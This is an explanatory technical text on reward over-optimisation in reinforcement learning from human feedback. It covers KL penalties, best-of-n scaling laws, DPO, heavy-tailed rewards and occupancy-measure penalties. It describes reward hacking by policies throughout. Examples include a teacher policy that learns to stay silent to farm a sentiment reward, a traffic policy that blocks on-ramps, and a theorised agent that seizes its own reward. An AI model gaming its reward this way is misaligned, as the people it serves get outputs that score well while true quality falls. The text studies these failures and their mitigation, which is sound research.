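One example is the riddle of what is full of holes but still holds water, with responses scored by a proxy model with 12 million parameters. The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, however, and the trend appears only in averages over many prompts. For the same riddle, the best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes that scored higher than the sponge on both models.

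### How quality rises and falls with distance

Gao and colleagues describe the average gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, with the initial policy's score set to 0. They fitted one curve to best-of-n and another to reinforcement learning, each with constants a and b that depend on the method and the proxy. Setting a curve's slope to zero gives its peak.

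| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Slope | a − 2b·d | a − b − b·log d |
| Distance d at the peak | a/(2b) | exp(a/b − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·exp(a/b − 1) |
| Distance d at which the whole gain is lost | a/b | exp(a/b) |

Best-of-n loses its whole gain when d is twice as large as at the peak, which makes the divergence four times as large. Reinforcement learning loses its whole gain when d is e times as large as at the peak, which makes the divergence about 7.4 times as large.

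Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, so the curve successfully predicted the later results. The curve for reinforcement learning is less reliable, because its slope is infinite at d = 0 and they say it probably does not hold near the starting point.

Random error in the proxy would not be enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly selects for noise, and each additional proxy point brings only

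Var(gold) / ( Var(gold) + Var(noise) )

additional gold points. With equal variances this is half a point, but it never becomes negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score reached a higher peak, at a greater divergence. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

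Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. Without a penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. A policy can change in ways that affect neither score but still add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a reward.

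### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues set the penalty weight β to zero for most of their reinforcement learning. In one experiment, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a proxy of the same size with several values of β. At a given divergence, the penalised policies had higher proxy scores than the unpenalised one, but their gold scores were not measurably better. A larger β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping an unpenalised run at that divergence.

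The higher proxy score is expected, because the tilted distribution has the highest expected reward of any distribution at the same divergence from the reference model. In this experiment, the penalty gave the policy a higher proxy score per nat of divergence, but the additional points did not raise its score from the gold model.

If this holds generally, β determines how far from the initial model the policy settles, but not how good it is at that distance. A developer could instead train without the penalty, save copies of the policy along the way and keep the one at the best distance. The penalty would still be convenient, because a policy that settles does not have to be stopped at the right moment. But choosing either β or a saved copy would require knowing where true quality peaks, which the proxy score does not show.

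Gao and colleagues also report some evidence that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used default settings for PPO. PPO limits each round of updates, which slows the policy's movement away from its starting point even without a penalty. The experiment therefore compares PPO's limit alone with the same limit plus a penalty. The researchers report that PPO's indirect limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty, and they do not know why. A training method that allows larger steps might benefit more from the penalty.

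Policies trained with different values of β would overturn the result if, at the same divergence, their gold scores differed by clearly more than scores usually vary between random seeds. Comparing final scores after a fixed number of steps would not be enough, because the policies would then have different divergences.

Lambert claims the opposite in his textbook, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL distance, though training may take more steps to get there. He gives no data or source for this. The accompanying experiment used two reward models, each trained on one half of a preference dataset. The policy was optimised against one, and after about 150,000 training samples its gains no longer carried over to the other. As Lambert describes it, the experiment shows over-optimisation setting in as training continues but does not compare penalty weights.

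Gao and colleagues found that, at the same distance from the starting model, the penalty made no difference to the gold score and widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Lambert's claim would be right if policies were compared after the same number of training steps, since the penalised policy would have moved less by then. Gao and colleagues' result comes from one experiment, but it deserves more weight than Lambert's claim, which is given without evidence.

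### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the tilted distribution to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO then adjusts the policy to give the response people preferred a higher implied reward than the other. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference model, but DPO trains only on a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't directly penalise what the policy itself writes.

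In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, which use different loss functions. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β for each combination of method and model size. GPT-4 judged how often a model's summary was better than the human-written one in the dataset, and this win rate served as the gold score.

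Win rates again rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With small values of β, the 6.9-billion-parameter models mostly reached their best win rate in the first quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. At the same β, the smallest model moved much further from the reference and began to over-optimise almost at once. IPO kept the divergence lower and showed little or no over-optimisation at the largest size.

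Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the best-of-n form, fitted about equally well, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than of the curve's exact shape. The reinforcement-learning formula has no separate term for the penalty weight β, yet it describes runs with different weights. This agrees with the early-stopping result, but Rafailov and colleagues did not test whether β matters at a fixed distance.

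They also found a disadvantage of staying close to the reference model. For each model, they measured how much of the log-ratio between policy and reference could be predicted from a response's length alone. Length explained more of it in smaller models and in models with a tighter limit on divergence. They hypothesise that a model that can change only a little learns the simplest feature of the preferred responses. A strong penalty may thus keep the policy near the reference model while making it rely more on a crude signal such as length. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the over-optimisation.

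### Where a reward model is reliable

If quality falls because the policy writes responses unlike those the reward model learned from, distance from the reference model matters only indirectly. The reward model may be accurate for some responses far from the reference model and wrong about some close to it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which responses the reward model scores reliably. They trained it both to score responses and to predict each next token in its training responses. They count a response as supported if every token in it is a possible next token under these predictions.

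Their gold model had eight billion parameters and their proxies between 774 million and 2.7 billion. They collected responses throughout reinforcement learning, paired each with the initial policy's response to the same prompt, and checked whether the proxy and gold models scored the same one higher. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on, so part of the difference may come from timing, because later responses have undergone more selection for the proxy's errors.

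Dai and colleagues' method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation, assigns the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the values of supported ones unchanged. With it, the gold score kept rising at all three proxy sizes, while most of the other methods over-optimised. They also compared it with KL penalties of various strengths. The penalised policies began to over-optimise closer to the initial policy, while theirs was still improving further away. They conclude that the region within a given KL distance does not match the region where the reward model is accurate. A penalty strong enough to prevent errors also rules out good responses that the reward model could have judged correctly.

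This doesn't contradict the early-stopping result, which concerns different strengths of the same penalty. It shows that a different restraint can improve the relation between distance and quality. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a gold model is more consistent than people are, and that their method assumes the reward model is accurate on its own training distribution. If the reward model learned a wrong preference there, staying within that distribution offers no protection.

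### Tests with newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how far a policy should move given the amount of data behind its reward model. In their theory, the gold scores of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy with a divergence of K nats, guided by M comparisons, can then gain at most

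σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

The bound combines two limits. First, a policy that has moved K nats can gain at most σ√(2K), the same square-root relation that holds approximately for the tilted distribution. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. Even if the comparisons identified the best of these perfectly, its expected advantage would grow only like the maximum of that many normal draws, σ√(2 log(2pM)). The useful divergence is therefore about log(pM), which increases by only about 2.3 nats with ten times as much data.

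They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could achieve with best-of-n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M. A curve in log M explained nearly as much, 99.0%, and fitted this proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. These results support diminishing returns well, but support the square root less well.

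Aouad and colleagues also approximated the tilted distribution by reweighting 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference model, and found the same pattern. They did not train a policy in either test, so their experiments do not show whether a training run with a penalty differs from an unpenalised one that stops early. They name policy training as future work.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. A model wrote two stories for each prompt, a language model judge chose the better one, and they used DPO to train the writer on that choice. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on votes for stories on Reddit, supplied the gold rating as an Elo score, which is computed from wins in pairwise comparisons.

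Raychev and colleagues varied β from 0.1 down to 0.002, and the smallest value gave the highest gold rating. Across that range, the peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo, and the recorded divergence at the peak rose from about 0.06 to 0.89. These runs appear to be on the rising side of the hump, where a weaker penalty lets the policy make more progress in the same number of steps. They smoothed the divergence values before saving them, and they say the data are not enough to establish a precise trade-off curve or a safe limit. The runs ended at different distances, so they cannot settle the question about early stopping.

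Over-optimisation did appear elsewhere in the study. When the judge was a four-billion-parameter model that reasoned before each verdict, the gold rating of a policy of the same size rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With judges of this kind, an eight-billion-parameter policy peaked after about 130 steps, and a four-billion-parameter policy after 320. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly affected the position of the peak, but they measured it in nats, not steps, so the results may be compatible.

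The gold rating may also be unreliable. One highly rated policy opened 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold model gave higher ratings to policies trained with judges that issued only a verdict than to those trained with judges that reasoned first. In a small check, Raychev and colleagues asked a different judge to compare stories from the two groups. It preferred those from the verdict-only group in only 42 of 80 cases, too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

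### From learned rewards to hand-designed ones

All these measurements use rewards learned from comparisons. The general argument about over-optimisation applies to any reward, as in the earlier example with four outputs, but hand-designed rewards go wrong for different reasons. A reward model is unreliable mainly where it has little training data, so a larger model or more comparisons make it safer to optimise. A hand-designed rule has no training data, so the only way to fix a flaw is to rewrite the rule. The formula linking the useful divergence to the number of comparisons has no equivalent for rules.

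The shape of the curve also depends on the reward rule. If a checkable rule tests exactly what the designers want, the proxy score equals true quality and there is no decline to prevent. If the rule has a flaw that the policy can easily find, quality may collapse suddenly, and a smooth curve fitted to reward models would not predict when.

The early-stopping result is the least likely to carry over. It depends on the additional proxy points being worthless, but points from a rule that correctly measures part of the goal have some value. In the sulphur test by Olivecrona and colleagues, 66% of the reference model's molecules contained no sulphur, so discarding the rest would require a divergence of only ln(1/0.66), or about 0.42 nats. Much of the reward-only policy's divergence came from writing carbon chains. If it had stopped at 0.42 nats, it would probably still have produced more sulphur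 than a well-trained penalised policy at the same distance. Here the penalty should make a policy better at a given distance, although Olivecrona and colleagues did not make this comparison.

In the *Flow-GRPO* experiments on images, the penalty also preserved image quality better than stopping early did. Those experiments compared policies at equal reward, whereas Gao and colleagues compared them at equal distance from the starting model. Both findings could hold even for the same reward function, because when two policies earn the same score, the one closer to the starting model is better if the other has already passed its peak in true quality.

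A direct test would be fairly easy to run with checkable rewards. A developer could base a model's reward on half of a program's unit tests, use the full set as the gold score, and compare runs with different values of β at the same divergence.

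## When a small divergence still allows bad behaviour

A policy can have a small divergence from the reference model and still behave badly. It can earn enormous rewards from very rare outputs, switch once to a simple repeated behaviour that the reference model then confidently predicts will continue, or change each action slightly and reach states the reference model never reaches. The problem may also lie in the reference model, because networks trained on demonstrations can make their most confident predictions where they have no data. The theorems mostly show what a policy could do, and the experiments show milder versions of it.

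### Rare outputs with enormous rewards

Suppose the reference model's outputs earn a reward above t with probability 1/t², for every t of at least 1. The average reward is 2, and a reward above 10,000 occurs once in 100 million outputs. Now raise the chance of such an output to 0.1% and scale the other outputs down to make room. The divergence from the reference model is

0.001 · ln(0.001 / 0.00000001) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0115 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.01 nats,

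while the average reward rises by at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. Rarer outputs are an even better bargain. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to 0.001% adds just as much reward and costs only 0.00015 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this works for any heavy-tailed reward, meaning one whose tail probability falls more slowly than every exponential curve. For any target reward and any divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds the target and stays within that divergence. Their construction raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, which adds about c or more to the average. The cost is at most about

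(c/t) · log( 1 / P(r > t) ).

With a heavy tail, −log P(r > t) grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence approaches zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, the logarithm is exactly t and the divergence approaches c. Gaining ten extra points this way then requires about 10 nats, and the smallest divergence that can produce the same gain is 7.6 nats.

The result carries over to text, because a policy can reweight finished outputs according to their reward alone. Increasing the penalty weight β doesn't help either, because the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model is infinite for every β. The tilted distribution therefore doesn't exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum.

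Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as true quality plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed but true quality is not, a policy very close to the reference model can have an arbitrarily high proxy reward, but its average true quality can't be noticeably higher than the reference model's. They call this failure to improve true quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. True quality could fall far below the reference model's only if rare bad outputs did extreme damage.

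The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Reinforcement learning reinforces outputs it has sampled, and it would rarely sample one with a probability of one in 100 million. Kwa and colleagues also think that with a fixed β, reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which could let true quality improve. They worry more about a controller that holds the divergence at a target, as in some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments. The policy can then raise its reward by making its exploits more extreme, and offset the added divergence by exploiting less often or giving up some quality elsewhere. Once the expected reward is large, giving up quality is less of a loss.

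### Light tails, dependent errors and bounded rewards

Kwa and colleagues prove that when true quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. This happens because the factor exp((quality + error)/β) in the tilted distribution splits into one factor for quality and one for error, so selecting for error doesn't interfere with selecting for quality. For the result to hold as β approaches zero, the tails have to be thinner than every exponential, since otherwise the formula breaks down at some positive β.

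Independence is a strong assumption, and an unbiased proxy is not enough to replace it. Suppose true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy makes errors only on outputs with a quality between −1 and 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 2 and average zero at every level of quality. Almost every output with a very high score is then a mediocre one with a large positive error. Selecting for ever higher scores brings average quality to 1, and no further. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but the selection favours the top of the range in which errors occur.)

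They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and the scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

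Random samples provide little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. With the same divergence, a policy could instead produce only the best 1 in roughly 600,000 of Llama's ordinary outputs. The search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out a heavy tail.

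If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause is a dependence between error and quality, because the features that produce large errors may also make an output worse.

A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail problem. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its average to √(KL/2), which is 0.07 at a divergence of 0.01 nats. If true quality also lies between 0 and 1, the same limit applies to any loss of quality, whatever is wrong with the proxy. Many hand-designed rewards are bounded, including pass/fail tests and the scores from −1 to 1 in Olivecrona and colleagues' molecule experiments. But clipping a reward to make it bounded can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore the difference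 between a large loss and a ruinous one if its reward were clipped.

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes the Rényi divergence, which at order 2 is the logarithm of the average probability ratio, whereas KL is the average of the ratio's logarithm. In the example with a reward above 10,000, the Rényi divergence is 4.6 nats, while KL is 0.01 nats. The paper proves that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the reward if the reward's tail falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ. Many heavy tails meet this condition, but the example's 1/t² tail does not.

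Rules without an upper limit remain a concern. For example, a rule might give a point each time a phrase is repeated. If the reference model always had a 50% chance of stopping after each repeat, the reward would have an exponential tail. But language models become more confident in a repetition the longer it goes on. If the chance of stopping after n repeats were 2/n, the probability of more than n repeats would fall only as roughly 1/n², up to the limit on output length.

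### A reference model that only predicts

A predictor's tendency to continue a simple pattern matters even when the reward is bounded. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out that the reference model only predicts what trusted people would do. Suppose those people never take some action, but the reference model is uncertain and gives it a probability of 1%. If the model otherwise matches the people, KL(people‖reference), which its training minimises, is only about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the reference model also takes the action 1% of the time, so its divergence from the reference model is zero, but KL(policy‖people) is infinite.

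Their main theorem is about an ideal predictor called Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ. One such program might predict the trusted people well. Another might make the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, and then predict that the people will do whatever maximises the reward. Both programs fit the data equally well. If the second is Δ bits longer, its weight stays at 2^−Δ times the first one's, however much data the predictor has been given.

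A policy can take advantage of this by waiting for the event and then maximising the reward. Its log-ratio to the predictor cannot exceed Δ · ln 2. If Δ is 100 bits, the limit is about 69 nats in total, however many more actions the agent takes. Δ is mainly the number of bits needed to describe the event and the reward, so when both are simple, the policy can make this switch with only a small divergence.

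More training data barely helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that are missing from enormous datasets.

The argument assumes that the agent is capable enough to find a strategy that earns near-maximal reward, and that such a strategy is bad for people, for instance because the agent takes control of its own reward. It also assumes that the predictor uses Solomonoff induction, and no one can build such a predictor. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction idealises careful, open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there could also appear as real predictors improve.

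### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the effect in a real model, Cohen and colleagues used the base version of Mixtral-8x7B as both the reference model and a simulated student. They trained a policy to play the teacher in conversations of 256 tokens. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned 0.5.

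The researchers couldn't find a fixed β that worked. Either the policy found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the policy never learned anything. So they built a network whose total divergence over the whole conversation could not exceed a set limit, and trained policies with limits of 10 and 20 nats.

With 20 nats of divergence from Mixtral, the policy playing the teacher learned to say nothing, and the student then said nothing either. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more empty replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral also predicted silence, so staying silent added little. With 10 nats, the policy only partly learned this behaviour.

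GPT-3.5-turbo rated the reference model's teacher better than the 20-nat policy's in 88.7% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 84.7%. When conversations were longer but the limit stayed the same, empty replies were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20.

A behaviour that adds 10 nats of divergence can be one that the reference model would show about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in real conversations are silent even that often, though they did not measure it, so the policy was probably further from real people than from the model of them. The experiment also tests only part of the theory. The theorem's argument requires behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward. Silence is simple for a different reason, and the policy used it to exploit a generous score for empty replies. The experiment does support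 the claim that a policy can move a language model into a simple pattern with a one-time increase in divergence, then stay there with almost no further increase.

This makes β hard to set for long tasks. At β = 0.1, a switch in behaviour that adds 20 nats of divergence reduces the total reward by 2 points. If the new behaviour earns 0.1 more reward per reply, it makes up for that penalty after 20 replies. Long outputs tend to need a smaller β, but that also reduces the penalty for the one-time switch. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence of an output, since the average per token can stay low despite such a switch.

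They propose keeping the KL divergence but replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator. This imitator considers all the reasonably plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis gives it. Suppose one hypothesis puts 70% on action A and 30% on B, and another puts 50% on each. The imitator gives A 50% and B 30%, and uses the remaining 20% to ask a person for help. If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do, so a policy's divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people.

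The guarantee depends on the correct hypothesis staying in the plausible set, which a low enough threshold makes very likely. Requests for help also become rare over time. But no one knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. They also accept that the imitator may limit a policy that could have outperformed people.

### Small changes that add up

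An agent that acts over many steps can also reach unfamiliar situations without taking any unusual actions. Suppose the reference policy takes 10,000 steps, each left or right with equal probability, and the fine-tuned policy goes right 55% of the time. Each step adds only 0.005 nats of divergence. But the reference policy almost always ends within 300 steps of where it started, while the fine-tuned policy ends about 1,000 steps to the right. The divergence between the distributions of their final positions is 50 nats.

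Summing the penalty over all the steps also gives 50 nats, but the reward accumulates too. The move only has to add more than 0.005β of reward per step to be worthwhile.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, show this in a simulator of diabetes patients. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step stays close to it in its actions, but the patient's blood sugar ends up far outside the healthy range. They therefore compare how often two policies visit each state s and take each action a there. This is the occupancy measure,

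μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ],

where 1{…} is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the discount γ gives later steps less weight. In place of KL they use the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ_π‖μ_ref) = E_{μ_π}[ μ_π(s, a) / μ_ref(s, a) − 1 ],

which grows with the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm. In the earlier example of a heavy-tailed reward, it is about 100, compared with a KL divergence of 0.01.

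These choices come from a theorem about imperfect rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues assume only that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r, above zero, over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. Let G be a policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, in standard deviations. Its gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

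( G − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ) / r,

as long as the policy never does anything the reference policy would never do. With G = 1.5, χ² = 4 and r = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is 0.375. With r = 0.5 the bound is −0.46, which guarantees no improvement. The training objective follows from the bound: maximise the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on differences between action distributions can't provide a comparable guarantee in general.

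The penalties were tested in five settings. Four had hand-designed rewards with known flaws. In traffic control, for example, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. A policy trained on the proxy alone blocked the on-ramps, which let cars on the highway go faster. The fifth setting was a chatbot, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

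| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Blood sugar (thousands) | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy reward only | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | n/a | 6.86 |
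| χ² on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | n/a | 9.17 |

Every penalty, including the ordinary KL penalty on actions, was far better than none. But in the pandemic and blood-sugar tests, penalising actions did little more than return the policy to the reference level, while penalising states allowed a clear improvement in the blood-sugar test and a smaller one in the pandemic test. χ² was mostly only slightly better than KL. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the whole response is one action, so measuring divergence over actions is equivalent to measuring it over states. The two measures differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where the environment or another person responds along the way.

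The results somewhat overstate how well all the penalties work, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the weight for each one that gave the highest true reward, which a developer wouldn't know. The occupancy measure is also hard to compute, so they estimate it with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the policy's states and actions from those of the reference policy.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found that the discriminator had too little training. Policies trained with the original method still visited states that the reference policy never reached, where the correlation between the two rewards guarantees nothing. Training the discriminator for longer greatly reduced these visits. Liu, Sun and Zheng also replaced the bound with the exact worst case over all true rewards that have the assumed correlation.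 In the example with r = 0.8, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.375 to 0.41. Their policies were trained for the worst case and did better there than the original method's, and they were competitive on the actual true reward. The developer still has to supply r, and the values selected in the paper ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks.

### A reference model that is too sure of itself

The penalty can also do harm by holding the policy too close to a reference model that is wrong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied simulated robots whose reference policies had learned from a few expert demonstrations. For each state, a network predicts the expert's action as a normal distribution with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. They found that σ₀² shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations,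 where it should ideally be large because the states are unfamiliar. Training rewards the network for fitting the demonstrations but doesn't constrain its predictions elsewhere.

If the fine-tuned policy has mean μ and standard deviation σ, its divergence from the reference is

ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½.

If a Gaussian policy has standard deviation σ = 0.1 and its mean differs from the reference policy's by 0.3, the divergence is 4.5 nats when the reference's standard deviation σ₀ is also 0.1, and about 497 nats when σ₀ is 0.01. The penalty's pull on the policy's actions is proportional to 1/σ₀², so it is 100 times as strong in the second case. With the smaller σ₀, the policy therefore has to copy the reference's poor guesses in unfamiliar states almost exactly.

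Rudner and colleagues fixed the reference policy's mean actions at a level that achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and changed only the variance. Lower variance made the penalty and the gradients explode, and the policy's performance stagnated or collapsed. Setting a minimum variance keeps the penalty and gradients finite, but it did not solve the problem, because the reference policy is still no more uncertain in unfamiliar states than in familiar ones.

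They replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. In a test where a robot hand had to open a door, all the reference policies had the same mean actions, which succeeded about 80% of the time. With the Gaussian process's variance, the fine-tuned policy succeeded almost every time. With variances from neural networks, including ensembles, its success rate never exceeded 20%. The Gaussian process took more computation. On another task with 15,000 data points, it increased the time for each round of training from 12 seconds to 47.

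The experiments used continuous actions and small datasets, and a Gaussian process is not a practical model of text. A language model can still give a good token a probability near zero in an unfamiliar context, and the penalty for choosing that token would then be very large.

Rudner et al. and Cohen et al. both distrust the reference model in unfamiliar situations. Rudner et al. make it less certain there so that the policy can explore, whereas Cohen et al. make it more restrictive so that the policy stops and asks for help. Exploring makes sense for a simulated hand that can fail thousands of times without harm, but when a single mistake could be serious, it makes sense to ask first.

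## What drifting from the reference does to diversity and earlier skills

A policy that drifts from the reference model can lose alternative ways of solving a problem, as well as skills it had before fine-tuning. The usual penalty does little to protect variety, because dropping a whole type of answer adds only a small, bounded amount of divergence. Earlier skills mostly survive reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, with or without the penalty, apparently because the policy learns from its own outputs. This finding is less reassuring when the reward is heuristic, since the high-scoring outputs closest to the reference model may be exploits.

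### The price of dropping a type of answer

Suppose the reference model answers a question in two ways, each half the time, and fine-tuning makes the second way increasingly rare. KL(policy‖reference) then levels off at ln 2, while KL(reference‖policy) grows without limit.

| Share of the second type | KL(policy‖reference) | KL(reference‖policy) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
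| 1% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.0001% | 0.69 | 6.2 |
| 0% | 0.69 | infinite |

The usual penalty, KL(policy‖reference), averages over what the policy still produces, so an abandoned answer drops out of the average. The reversed penalty averages over what the reference model produces, so the abandoned answer still counts. (Researchers call the usual penalty "reverse KL" and the reversed one "forward KL", which is easy to mix up.)

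At β = 0.01, dropping half of the reference model's answers incurs a penalty of 0.007 points of reward. Under a pass/fail reward, the policy therefore scores higher overall if concentrating on one type of answer raises its success rate by more than 0.7 percentage points. Dymetman predicts this collapse for networks that can't drop the wrong answers of each type and keep the right ones.

The infinite penalty in the last row does not rule out a near-total loss either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reversed penalty also lets the best-rewarded strategy take almost all the probability once its advantage is large enough relative to β. The reversed penalty does protect variety better. In the example with two types, pushing the weaker one below 1% takes a reward gap of about 50β, compared with about 4.6β under the usual penalty.

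Measurements in *ARMOR* (2026) fit this picture. Raising β sharply reduced KL(policy‖reference), but KL(reference‖policy) fell much more slowly, which suggests that the policies had dropped answers the reference model still gave. The usual penalty does preserve some variety, though. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds, in a theoretical study of path planning, that variety keeps declining without it. However, the penalty also lowers accuracy on the training problems, and its benefit depends on the reference model being reasonably capable.

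### One attempt and many attempts

Researchers often measure the loss of variety with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k independently sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Pass@1 can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose each problem can be solved by only one of two methods, and the model can't predict which. The reference model picks a method at random, and the right method works 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 20% and its pass@16 is 97%. After fine-tuning, the model always uses the first method, which now works 90% of the time on the half of the problems it suits and never on the rest. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@16 falls to 50%.

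*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a run in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. A penalty that weak could hardly have protected diversity, but it is not clear why it lowered pass@128.

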